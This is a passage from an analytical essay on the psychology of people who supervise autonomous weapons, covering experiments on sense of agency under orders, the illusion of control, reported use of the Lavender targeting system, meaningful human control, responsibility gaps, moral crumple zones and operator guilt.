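An operator also works for a commander, and orders can weaken the sense of agency even without automation. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested this with women students who took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could gain five pence by pressing a key that harmed the victim. In one group the victim lost five pence, and in the other she received a painful electric shock. The agents chose freely in one condition, while in the other an experimenter stood beside them and told them what to do each time. Each press produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agents estimated the delay.

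The agents' estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 milliseconds when they acted under orders. Their estimates under orders were not significantly different from those they gave when the experimenter pushed their finger down on the key. Whether they had harmed anybody on that trial made no significant difference, so the weaker sense of agency seems to have come from taking orders in general.

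In a second experiment, Caspar and her colleagues recorded the brain activity of 20 participants, after exclusions, and asked them how responsible they felt. An early electrical response to the tone was about a quarter smaller when participants followed orders than when they chose freely. On average, they felt 87 per cent responsible when they chose freely, 35 per cent when they obeyed and 18 per cent when someone else moved their finger. The researchers conclude that people who say they were "only obeying orders" may be describing a real difference in experience, not just making up an excuse afterwards, but add that this does not make obeying orders a valid defence.

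In the first experiment, the free choices always came before the orders, so boredom or practice could have lengthened the later estimates. A follow-up, *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), varied the sequence and still found shorter estimates for free choices (437 milliseconds) than for orders (487 milliseconds).

The follow-up also added a third student, the commander, who told the agent whether to shock the victim. The commanders did not seem to gain the agency that the agents lost, since their time estimates were practically the same whether they were giving the orders (477 milliseconds) or just watching (475). They rated themselves 81.5 per cent responsible, so they knew the decision was theirs. They also ordered slightly more shocks than they gave as free agents, 31.6 out of 60 compared with 29.2.

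The operator of an autonomous weapon resembles both of these students, because the operator follows a commander's orders and directs something else to do the killing. Students in both positions had a weak implicit sense of agency, though nobody knows whether directing a machine feels like ordering a person. Aborting an attack may not restore this sense of agency if the operator experiences it as defying the mission. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when disobeying helped someone.

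These experiments measured people's sense of agency over a few minutes and did not track their wellbeing, so they don't show that automation or obedience makes people unhappy. A weak sense of agency can be a relief, as it may have been for some students who earned money by doing what they were told. It becomes powerlessness when a person wants a different outcome and cannot bring it about. Operators could therefore feel relieved or tormented by the same automated attack, depending on whether they think it is right.

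### Feeling in command until it matters

People can also feel more control than they have. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets to office workers and let some of them choose their own. When she later asked how much they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted several times as much as those who had not, although choosing did not improve their chances. Langer called this the illusion of control.

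A supervisor's screen could create a similar illusion of control. It may show each drone's position and camera feed, the confidence score for each match and a map of the area searched. This makes supervisors feel in command because on ordinary days the information is accurate and the drones behave as expected. But watching the drones closely does not give supervisors power over them, and on a quiet shift they have little chance to notice this.

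Then the enemy starts jamming. Two of the pictures freeze, the map shows one vehicle in two places, and one drone rates a match at 96 per cent while another rates the same vehicle at 40. The supervisor has seconds to decide whether to abort, and may not know whether an abort command would reach the drones. They have lost both their actual power and their feeling of control when civilians may be about to die. They could be worse off than a supervisor who had never felt in command, because they had counted on being able to step in and perhaps accepted the job on that understanding.

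Some designs could make this sudden loss of control more likely. Longo describes systems with adaptive autonomy, which estimate the operator's mental state, sometimes from brain activity, and reallocate tasks when the workload is high. This may prevent mistakes, but the machine could also take over from a struggling operator in the middle of a crisis. In a paper for the think tank HCSS (2025), Miller grants that the unpredictability of weapons that keep learning in use can also reduce effective control. An operator who last trained with such a weapon a month ago may still feel confident about how it behaves, even though its behaviour has changed since then.

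Laboratory studies have firmly established the illusion of control, but its effect on people who supervise weapons is still a prediction. That prediction suggests that armies should train supervisors with images that freeze, incorrect positions and an abort command that sometimes fails. Such training would probably make supervisors feel less in control from day to day, but they would better understand the limits of what they could do. They would have less reason to blame themselves afterwards for failing to do something that was impossible.

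### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known testimony about approving targets chosen by a machine comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call, and The Guardian also reported on their testimony. The officers described Lavender, software that rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. According to Abraham, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. After officers checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 per cent correct, the army widely allowed its staff to rely on the lists.

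One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target at that stage and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Some officers said they mainly checked whether the target was a man. At this speed, an officer who approved 60 names a day would spend 20 minutes on them, and with an error rate of 10 per cent, about six would be wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch very few of these errors, since most of the people the software wrongly marked were men.

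The Israeli army rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said such systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives. The dispute is partly about what the rules required and partly about what people did, since analysts could have had a duty to examine each target independently and still spent 20 seconds on it.

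If the testimony is accurate, the officer had authority, and he had some actual power because he could have refused a name. But he lacked the information and the time to know which names to refuse. Rejecting one in ten at random would have spared the wrongly marked people only by luck. His remark about being a stamp suggests that he also had little sense of agency, even though no attack could follow without somebody's approval.

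He didn't say that this made him suffer. Another officer, who like many colleagues had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier." This is some evidence that machines can lighten the burden of killing. It also fits the worry that they do so by keeping people from thinking about whom they kill. Journalists' wartime interviews with six anonymous officers cannot show which reaction was more common or how long either lasted.

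### What real control requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer lacks causal power if the abort command arrives too late, and lacks access to the facts if the screen shows a 96 per cent match but not the clinic next door. Exhaustion at the end of a night shift can undermine their self-control, and their intentions are wrong if they mainly want to clear the queue.

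By this standard, the officer with 20 seconds had some causal power but poor access to the facts. Adding a second officer with another 20 seconds would not fix this, but letting each officer approve at most ten names a day might help.

Diplomats and engineers more often talk about "meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account of it with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a drone is attacking a launcher that moves next to a clinic, and the drone's users would want the attack called off for that reason, the drone must call it off to meet this condition. Tracing requires someone in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do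 and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

Neither condition requires the operator to be the person in control. An engineer or a commander could satisfy tracing while the operator understands very little. Tracking can even leave the operator with less to do, since a drone that reliably recognises clinics does not need a human to watch for them. A weapon could thus be under meaningful human control in this sense while its operator feels like a spectator. Good tracking would still help the operator, because fewer attacks would go wrong.

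*Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study by van Diggelen and colleagues of how specialists in military operations, philosophy and engineering think about meaningful control. The specialists agreed that both systems and operators need moral sensitivity, but disagreed about the nature of autonomy and how much initiative a system may take. They saw control as having cognitive, moral, organisational and technical sides, so that putting a human in the loop would not be enough.

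The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues are more relevant to wellbeing because they concern the person at the screen. Meeting them would considerably reduce powerlessness, but it might not relieve the operator overall, because people with control also make choices they may regret. An operator with time to think and a working abort button would still face the dilemma of the launcher next to the clinic.

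In 1971 the psychologist Jay Weiss found that rats able to prevent electric shocks developed fewer stomach ulcers than rats that received the same shocks without any control. When preventing a shock also brought a brief shock, the rats with control developed more ulcers than the others. Findings in rats may not apply to people in control rooms, but the experiment suggests why control may protect operators less when every way of using it is painful.

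This is no reason to keep operators ignorant or powerless. Effective oversight protects the people the weapon might kill, so it would still be justified even if operators lost some sleep over it. But armies should not treat better control as a substitute for supporting operators afterwards.

Another idea is to make the human think faster. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers pilots who supervise armed, AI-enabled drones from their own aircraft, and the growing risk that they will fall behind the AI's outputs. Technology that augments human thinking could in principle let them keep up, but the article warns against using it. A further objection concerns the pilot's wellbeing. A commander could use each gain in speed to assign more drones, leaving the pilot no more time for each decision than before.

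### Deciding in advance

Operators who have no time to decide during an attack might make more of their decisions beforehand. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on military AI, proposed this in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Devitt modelled the proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. In an advance control directive, the people in command would deliberate before an operation and record what they authorise an autonomous system to do, and under what conditions. The proposal is meant for operations too fast for human judgement and for those so slow that nobody could stay alert throughout.

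For the drones on the road, a directive might permit attacks on launchers for two hours, forbid any attack within 300 metres of a clinic, and require the drones to return if two of them classify a vehicle differently. The supervisor could spend an afternoon thinking through such cases with a lawyer and an engineer, instead of five seconds during the attack. If control over goals does preserve the sense of agency, writing the directive could restore some of the agency that supervisors lose by not flying or aiming. It would also give them a record to consult when they later ask themselves whether they took the decision seriously.

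The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because patients decide about their own bodies, whereas the people who write a directive for a weapon decide about other people's. A directive also helps only in situations that its writers anticipated, and it does not resolve Sari's earlier legal objection that nobody can verify an object before it has been found. It will do little for operators who did not help to write it. A supervisor who inherits a directive from the previous shift has another set of orders to follow, and following orders brings a weak sense of agency. Armies could reduce this problem by having each supervisor review the directive before taking over, with the right to tighten it.

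### Challenging the machine

Even a good directive will sometimes produce a target that looks wrong. Longo argues that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does, throughout its design, deployment and review. Besides aborting an attack, a supervisor might contest an output by asking what the match is based on, marking it as mistaken so that the other drones stop relying on it, or demanding a second opinion while the attack is paused. Operators could also object to a target profile before deployment, and afterwards insist on an investigation of a strike they had doubts about.

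The design of the software affects whether people use such rights. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found that people can come to rely on an AI's recommendations, and proposes that advisers encourage reflection rather than provide conclusions. It suggests prompting users to consider specific ethical guidelines before they make a final decision. A targeting system could similarly ask the supervisor what would count against the match. With only 20 seconds, though, the supervisor would click through this question without considering it, so a right to contest has to include the time to use it.

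The organisation has to treat questioning the machine as part of a supervisor's job. If cadets feel less agency when they disobey, a supervisor who must defy a commander to question the machine may get little sense of control from doing so. If the commander instead ordered supervisors to hold any attack they doubted, they would be obeying when they held one. But some launchers would escape while people checked, and a commander under fire might soon withdraw the order.

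The effect on operators would also depend on what happens when they raise a challenge. Suppose a supervisor flags 30 doubtful matches in a month, the commander overrules all 30, and two of the vehicles turn out to have been carrying families. The supervisor would probably feel more powerless after giving a correct warning that made no difference than if they had never had the right to object.

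## Responsibility assigned and responsibility felt

People who could not have changed an outcome do not deserve blame for it, and they seem to have no reason to blame themselves. But others may still blame an operator who had no real control, and an operator may feel responsible when nobody else holds them responsible. Philosophers and lawyers have written a great deal about who should answer for what an autonomous weapon does, but far fewer researchers have asked how responsible its operators feel.

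### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a harm warrants blame but nobody deserves it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem for learning machines in 2004. *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) uses one of his examples, a program that learns to recognise lung cancer cells from microscope images. Its behaviour changes with the images it has processed, so neither its programmers nor the doctors who use it can fully predict what it will do.

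In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who would be guilty of the war crime. His argument needs four premises:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. If the weapon picked the target in a way that nobody programmed or predicted, neither its designers nor its commander had that control.
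3. The weapon cannot take the blame, because there is no way to punish a machine.
4. Somebody ought to answer for killing soldiers who are surrendering.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. He reasons that if the designers warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the responsibility passes to the commander who sent it out anyway. But the commander did not control the machine's choices, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander for them.

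Most replies dispute premise 2. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can control a weapon through what they decide before launch. Suppose an anti-tank weapon relies on radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when enemy tanks are out but farmers are not. They can also limit its range, make it switch off after an hour, and require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks. If it still destroys a bulldozer, its users knowingly took that risk. Wood compares them with a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing. The soldier cannot control where the fragments go and knows a civilian might be inside, but is still responsible for throwing it.

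This is a good answer for weapons whose behaviour stays within known limits. But Wood assumes that users understand the weapon and act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, which are the hardest cases for Matthias and Sparrow. For these weapons, Royakkers and Olsthoorn report a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that they call a "blank check". Under this proposal, a sufficiently senior officer agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever the robot does, and if no officer is willing, the army should not deploy it.

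Signing such a cheque would not make the officer guilty of an unforeseeable crime, any more than offering to serve his son's sentence for theft makes a father a thief. It would still oblige somebody to investigate the death, explain it to the family and arrange compensation, and it would give a senior officer a strong personal reason to refuse a weapon that nobody understands.

Neither reply helps the supervisor at the screen much. Wood mostly writes as if one person learns the weapon's weaknesses, sets its limits and launches it. In practice, an engineer may build the target profile, a commander may choose the area and a supervisor may switch the drones on. Each can say, with some truth, that a mistake was mostly someone else's fault. Many people may therefore be responsible without any agreement about which of them should answer for it, and blame can easily fall on whoever was closest to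 the event.

### Crumple zones and cooked apples

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person who barely controlled an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the passengers do not take the full force.

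*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2023) describes how a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying her, changing from "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had turned down the safety settings because frequent alerts distracted its drivers, and it had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The driver was looking at her phone. In Devitt's account, Uber escaped liability and the driver took all the blame.

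Uber's safety driver was partly to blame, because she could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that usually works. Researchers have known this since the Second World War, when British radar operators missed more signals the longer they were on watch. Uber gave the monitoring to one person and removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. A drone supervisor at the end of a night shift is in much the same position.

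Devitt's military example is the 2015 American air attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with reprimands, retraining or removal from command. It never answered the charity's question about who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. This example is less clear than the Uber case because a general was among those disciplined.

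Armies often blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who killed on purpose, or "mad apples", who snapped. The political scientist Neta Crawford objects that this hides the rules, training and procedures that made the deaths likely. Devitt adds the "cooked apple", a good soldier whom the army has put in an untenable position. Such soldiers want to protect civilians, but the system they work with gives them too little time, information or freedom to do so.

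Devitt thinks working with AI can injure soldiers in two ways. They can become moral crumple zones, who bear blame that belongs to others, or extreme moral witnesses, who experience the humanity of the people they attack so intensely that harming them goes against their beliefs. Close scrutiny of targets, which the law may require, makes the second injury more likely.

To remedy extreme witnessing, Devitt suggests borrowing from social media companies, whose software can screen out disturbing material before human moderators see it. An army could shorten the footage that each operator has to watch, or divide it among a team. A supervisor who sees only four seconds of the aftermath may be less distressed, but may also miss the toys on the road that show the target profile was wrong. Dividing the footage seems safer because someone still sees each part. Devitt leaves each country to decide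 how much of the harm its operators should experience, but considers it negligent to build the system without deciding.

### Guilt, agent-regret and tragic remorse

Suppose the sensors on one of the supervisor's drones match a lorry's load of drainage pipes to launch tubes, and the drone destroys the lorry and kills the driver. Everyone followed the rules. The target profile had passed its tests, the lawyers had approved the area, and the supervisor looked at the lorry for the five seconds available and saw nothing wrong. The supervisor could still feel terrible about it in at least three ways.

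Guilt involves a belief that one did wrong. It would be warranted if the supervisor had been reading messages on a phone when the alert came. In this case the belief is mistaken, although people can easily feel guilty before they have worked out whether they did anything wrong.

A person can feel agent-regret without believing they did anything wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams explained it with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears about the accident will regret it, but the driver's regret is different because he is the one who killed the child. He will probably want to do something for the parents, and people would think badly of him if he felt no worse than a passer-by.

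The supervisor can likewise think, "My drone killed him." The comparison with Williams's driver is imperfect, because the driver was steering when he hit the child, while the supervisor had started a machine earlier and let it carry on. But in another respect the supervisor is more deeply involved, having meant the drones to kill somebody, whereas the driver was only delivering goods.

Tragic remorse goes further than agent-regret, because the person feels they have failed morally even though they did nothing objectively wrong. The supervisor might think that it was their job to protect the civilians on that road, and that following the rules is a poor excuse to give the dead man's family. The remorse would probably be sharper if the supervisor had wondered about the pipes but let the attack run because a real launcher could have fired on troops nearby, since either choice would then have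 risked somebody's life.

### Telling the supervisor "it was not your fault"

Colleagues will probably try to comfort the supervisor by saying, "It wasn't your fault." This is true, and it can help if the supervisor has the facts wrong. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how clear the signs were. Watching the recording again at normal speed might convince the supervisor that nobody could have recognised the pipes in five seconds. The trial of Trauma-Informed Guilt Reduction also provides some support for correcting exaggerated blame.

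But "fault" covers only part of what people mean by responsibility. Devitt draws on the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, a 2023 statement that separates five kinds: causal responsibility (what made an event happen), role responsibility (whose duty it was to do something about it), moral responsibility, legal responsibility, and the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. Telling the supervisor that it was not their fault denies moral blame, and perhaps legal liability, but their drone still caused the death and protecting civilians was still part of their job. A supervisor who feels agent-regret may therefore agree that they were not at fault and still feel no better.

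The philosopher David Sussman, whom *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes, thinks that other people ought to excuse Williams's driver, but that the driver ought to "put up real resistance" when they try. On this view, a supervisor who argues with colleagues who offer comfort is neither confused nor ill. But there must be some limit, because a driver who still cannot work ten years later is no better a person than one who wrote to the parents, helped to pay for the funeral and eventually drove again.

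Reassurance can also isolate the supervisor. If an inquiry finds that nobody was at fault, the family has no one to be angry with and may never receive an apology. The supervisor may then be the only person who still feels that somebody should answer for the death, and may take the blame partly for that reason. A commander might do better to say, "You did what you could in five seconds. We gave you only five seconds, and now we are going to see his family." This clears the supervisor of fault while acknowledging their part in the death. The suggestion is a guess, but it fits Litz and Walker's emphasis on repairing relationships and doing good for others.

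### Moral disengagement

Other operators will feel too little responsibility, through what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. An operator might think that the computer chose the target, that the lawyers approved it, or that anyone else in the chair would have let the attack run. Some of these thoughts may be true. They become disengagement when the operator uses them to avoid thinking about what happened.

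Royakkers and Olsthoorn argue that operating armed robots from a screen makes war impersonal and the enemy seem less human, and that it leads operators to leave moral questions to the technology, especially when they have to decide quickly. They argue that operators need control over their decisions and "a vivid awareness of what is at stake" to decide responsibly. It is hard to give operators that awareness while also protecting them from becoming extreme moral witnesses.

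Devitt tries to combine the two by borrowing Aristotle's idea that each virtue lies between two vices. Moral engagement is the virtue, and the vices are moral disengagement and moral injury, which is treated as an overdeveloped sense of responsibility. The scheme is useful to designers as a reminder that reducing distress can go too far. But it does not fit everyone with a moral injury. An operator whose carelessness killed a family may have an accurate sense of responsibility and still break down. Calling an injury a vice also seems harsh. And a person can suffer from both disengagement and injury, for example by shutting out the deaths for years and then being unable to think of anything else.

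Wood argues that autonomous weapons may be less of a danger here than software that only recommends targets. People who launch an autonomous weapon must think through the attack beforehand, including who else might be in the area. People who use recommendation software get the machine's conclusion first and can defer to it. Wood says that they then stop acting as moral beings and become "meat-robots pressing buttons". The contrast is convincing for someone who plans the attack, but a supervisor who takes over another person's settings at the start of a shift hasn't thought the attack through and is closer to the user of recommendation software.

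The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry that the more easily soldiers can blame their machines, the less care they will take to prevent mistakes. People seem to behave like this when money is at stake. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give another person gave significantly less. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. So were those who generally cared more about others, presumably because they would have felt worse about being selfish on their own. If this carries over to weapons, the most conscientious soldiers may be the most tempted to share a decision with a machine.

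Scientific American reports similar results from research with thousands of participants, who were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to AI, especially when they could give instructions that did not explicitly ask for cheating. A weapon's target profile can be vague in a similar way. A commander can order a lower confidence setting so that fewer launchers escape, without saying that the weapon will also kill more lorry drivers.

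There is also some contrary evidence. In experiments for the Australian Army, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* found that an AI that helped people interpret what they saw made no significant difference to whether they chose to shoot. But the situations were fairly simple, and participants were confident in what they saw for themselves. A supervisor, by contrast, often has little to look at except what the weapon's sensors provide.

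### Moral enmeshment and luck

Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that supervisors would hand over their responsibility so easily. He argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that they would become morally enmeshed with their machines and so feel the moral weight of what the machines do.

This idea comes partly from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who thought that people and tools form a "collective" when they pursue a goal together. When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour would say that the two reach it together. Alexander applies this to a Marine and a rifle. After firing, the Marine cannot control the wind or stop a passer-by from stepping into the bullet's path, but still feels responsible for whom it hits. Similarly, a company commander cannot control each Marine in the field, but feels responsible if one of them commits a crime.

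Alexander admits that Latour's theory can be challenged. It is a proposal about how to describe actions, and people could accept the description without feeling anything in particular. The comparison with a commander is more persuasive, but commanders train their Marines, know them and can talk to them about what they did, whereas a supervisor may know very little about why a drone attacked.

Alexander also cites research on bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for some that were destroyed, and asked for damaged robots' original parts to be repaired rather than replaced. In rare cases, they risked their own safety to protect a robot. These soldiers clearly grew attached to their robots, but attachment could either increase or reduce an operator's sense of responsibility. A supervisor who regards a drone as a comrade might feel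 answerable for it, or might blame it as they would a human comrade.

Another study that Alexander quotes, by Victoria Groom and colleagues, may even count against his view. People who steer a robot remotely can come to feel that it is part of themselves, but they respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person. If so, the pilot of an ordinary drone may be more enmeshed with it than the supervisor of an autonomous one.

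Alexander's strongest argument comes from moral luck, which occurs when people judge someone partly for things outside that person's control. Two supervisors might use the same settings on similar roads and be equally careful, but a lorry full of pipes drives down only one of the roads. According to the first premise of the argument for a responsibility gap, the supervisors are equally blameless. Yet one of them has to live with a death, and few people would expect the two to feel the same. Alexander makes a similar point about a passenger whose self-driving car kills a pedestrian.

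Autonomy could also expose each operator to more bad luck. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that every attack has a 1 in 200 chance of killing a civilian by mistake, however careful the operator is. A pilot who carries out ten attacks has about a 5 per cent chance of being involved in at least one such death, while a supervisor who oversees 100 has about a 39 per cent chance. If one supervisor replaces ten pilots, the expected number of deaths is the same, but one person is connected to all of them.

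Alexander has no data from operators of autonomous weapons and calls his article a theoretical exploration. He claims only that some supervisors would suffer and that armies should prepare for it.

### Sharing a decision with a machine

Soldiers report feeling less responsible when a machine takes part in a harmful decision, but the drop is small. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. As in Salatino's earlier study, the participants played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack.

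Some scenarios had a clear answer, while others were dilemmas in which attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure and holding fire could harm allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, sometimes with a recommendation from an AI. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
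|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.22 |
| With AI | 69.11 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.26 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.82 |
| Dilemmas, 15 seconds | 73.82 |
| Dilemmas, 4 seconds | 70.28 |

The effect of the AI was statistically clear (p = 0.002), but it was only about six points on a scale of 200. Even with an AI or only four seconds to decide, participants felt largely responsible. They attacked in 60 per cent of the dilemmas, compared with 96 per cent of the scenarios where attacking was clearly right and 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong. Salatino and colleagues had expected people under time pressure to rely more on the AI and decide differently as a result, but they report no such effect on how often people attacked.

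Nobody died in this experiment. The participants were cadets at a military academy, who may have learned that good officers say they are responsible, so their ratings could be higher than what they felt. They saw the outcome before giving their rating, but the results do not separate good outcomes from bad ones. Comparing the two would have been a simple test of moral luck.

Salatino's earlier study, *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, helps to explain the drop. The drop occurred with both a cautious and an aggressive AI, so the cadets were probably not just using the machine as an excuse for violence. Neither experiment compared soldiers with civilians. In both, the AI only gave advice and the human decided, so the drop might be larger for a supervisor who merely lets an attack run. In Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator, people felt less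 and less that they had caused a manoeuvre as the computer took over more of it.

### Whom other people blame

How much others blame the operator depends on how they see the machine. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed 239 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military personnel, and 294 civilians recruited online. Each person read about a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul, Iraq. The drone attacks an approaching vehicle and kills the four people inside, including a known insurgent, and five children playing nearby.

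In one version a human operated the drone, and in another it was autonomous. A third version described an autonomous drone that "independently deliberates" and weighs the pros and cons before it attacks. The respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the drone was to blame.

| Respondents | Human-operated drone | Autonomous drone | "Deliberating" autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
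| Dutch defence staff | 23 | 15 | 18 |
| Civilians | 29 | 49 | 50 |

The defence staff blamed the human-operated drone somewhat more, which surprised Verdiesen and colleagues. The civilians blamed the autonomous drones more. Neither sample was representative, and the researchers warn against comparing the two directly.

The survey measured blame only for the drone, so it does not show whether the public would blame the machine and spare its supervisor. People could blame the drone more without blaming its supervisor any less. Some respondents may have blamed the human-operated drone as a way of blaming its crew. Others may have thought that a machine cannot be to blame for anything, which could explain the low scores among defence staff. *AI in the Sky* reports that only 51 per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about an autonomous drone in a scenario where a missile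 strike would endanger a child. To find out how much blame supervisors would face, researchers would have to ask about the drone, the supervisor, the commander and the manufacturer separately.

### When blame and feeling come apart

Whether or not other people blame them, operators may or may not feel responsible. Each of these four combinations tends to cause a different kind of harm.

| | The operator feels responsible | The operator does not feel responsible |
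|---|---|---|
| **Others blame the operator** | Shame and withdrawal, which excessive blame makes worse | Anger at being a scapegoat |
| **Others do not blame the operator** | Lonely regret that reassurance does not reach | Little distress, but a risk of carelessness or of a late reckoning |

Suppose that after the attack on the pipe lorry, newspapers and senior officers accuse the supervisor of negligence. A supervisor who already feels responsible may take the accusation as proof, and see themselves as a killer instead of someone who took part in a terrible mistake. This is probably the most dangerous combination, since the people who might have corrected the supervisor's view are confirming it. If the supervisor really was careless, though, fair blame could help by giving them something definite to admit and a chance to make amends.

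A supervisor who rejects the accusation is more likely to become bitter, particularly if the superiors who set the five-second limit keep their jobs. The bitterness may be justified, but a supervisor who is busy fighting an unfair charge has little reason to ask whether they could have done better, and can overlook a real mistake.

A supervisor's distress is easy to overlook when they feel responsible but nobody blames them. No inquiry will call them back, and their friends may tire of hearing about the lorry driver. Stephan, the Dutch veteran of Srebrenica, was in a similar position when people told him he could not have done anything.

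A supervisor whom nobody blames and who feels no responsibility causes the fewest problems for the army. Feeling no responsibility can be sensible for a trainee who only watched a copy of the screen, but it is more worrying in someone who activated the weapon. Distress may also come later. *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick as observing that troops who fight at a distance may not think of their enemies as human again until long after their service, so an assessment a month after the strike would miss their distress.

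### Settling responsibility in advance

Devitt proposes two tools that armies could use before they deploy a system. The first adds questions about responsibility to the critical decision method, an interview in which people go back over a difficult decision step by step. The interviewer would ask operators when they did and did not feel responsible, when they felt free to apply their own considerations, and when they felt capable of making the decision. Researchers would combine the answers with existing tests of how well operators understood the situation.

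After a training exercise, for example, a supervisor might say that they felt responsible while drawing the search area, but stopped feeling responsible when the drones began to report more matches than anyone could read. The designers would then know where to slow the system down. If the commander thought the supervisor was still responsible at that point, they would have found a moral crumple zone before anyone was killed.

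The second tool is a scorecard that researchers developed for the workplace safety authorities in New South Wales to assess AI's risks to workers. Devitt adds military examples to it. People may trust a targeting system too much, lose the ability to judge targets themselves, or have no way to check its recommendations before passing them on. A tool meant to warn of civilians near a target might be used to attack everyone who moves there. The scorecard also covers work that makes high demands but gives people little control, a combination that increases strain.

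The scorecard directs attention to the people who choose the equipment and design the jobs, and British law gives this some support. In a 2013 case about soldiers who had died in Iraq, the Supreme Court said it would be easier to find fault with earlier decisions about training and equipment than with decisions made in contact with the enemy. That case concerned the state's duty to its own soldiers, but the reasoning also fits a supervisor who has only five seconds to act, because whoever approved that limit had months to think about it.

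The interview records how responsible people feel and the scorecard lists hazards, but neither settles who should take the blame. An army would still have to write down who answers for the target profile, the area, the confidence setting and the decision to let an attack proceed, and make sure each of these people had the time and knowledge to do their part.

Devitt reports no trial of either tool with weapon operators. The scorecard's developers based it on published research and consultations about civilian workplaces, and Devitt says that armies would need to modify it. The interview questions are still a proposal. A trial could put them to supervisors after a simulated mistake, ask a separate panel whom it would blame, and see whether the answers reveal mismatches that commanders had missed. The supervisors would need a guarantee of confidentiality, because few would admit to having felt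 like a spectator if an inquiry into a real death might later use the admission against them.

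## Mistrust of the machine and of the organisation

Supervisors have to trust that engineers tested the target profile properly, that the confidence scores are meaningful, and that their commander will stand by them if an attack goes wrong. To admit that they felt like spectators, they also have to trust the army to keep their answers confidential. They can check very little of this during a shift. How they cope therefore depends partly on what and whom they trust, and on whether that trust is justified.

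### Relying on a weapon and trusting it

Relying on something means acting as if it will work, while trusting it also means being open to betrayal. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he had never offered to tell them the time.

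In their abstract for the Asser Institute, Molendijk and colleagues likewise describe trust as a social and moral expectation that involves accepting one's vulnerability. People need trust because they cannot be certain of the outcome.

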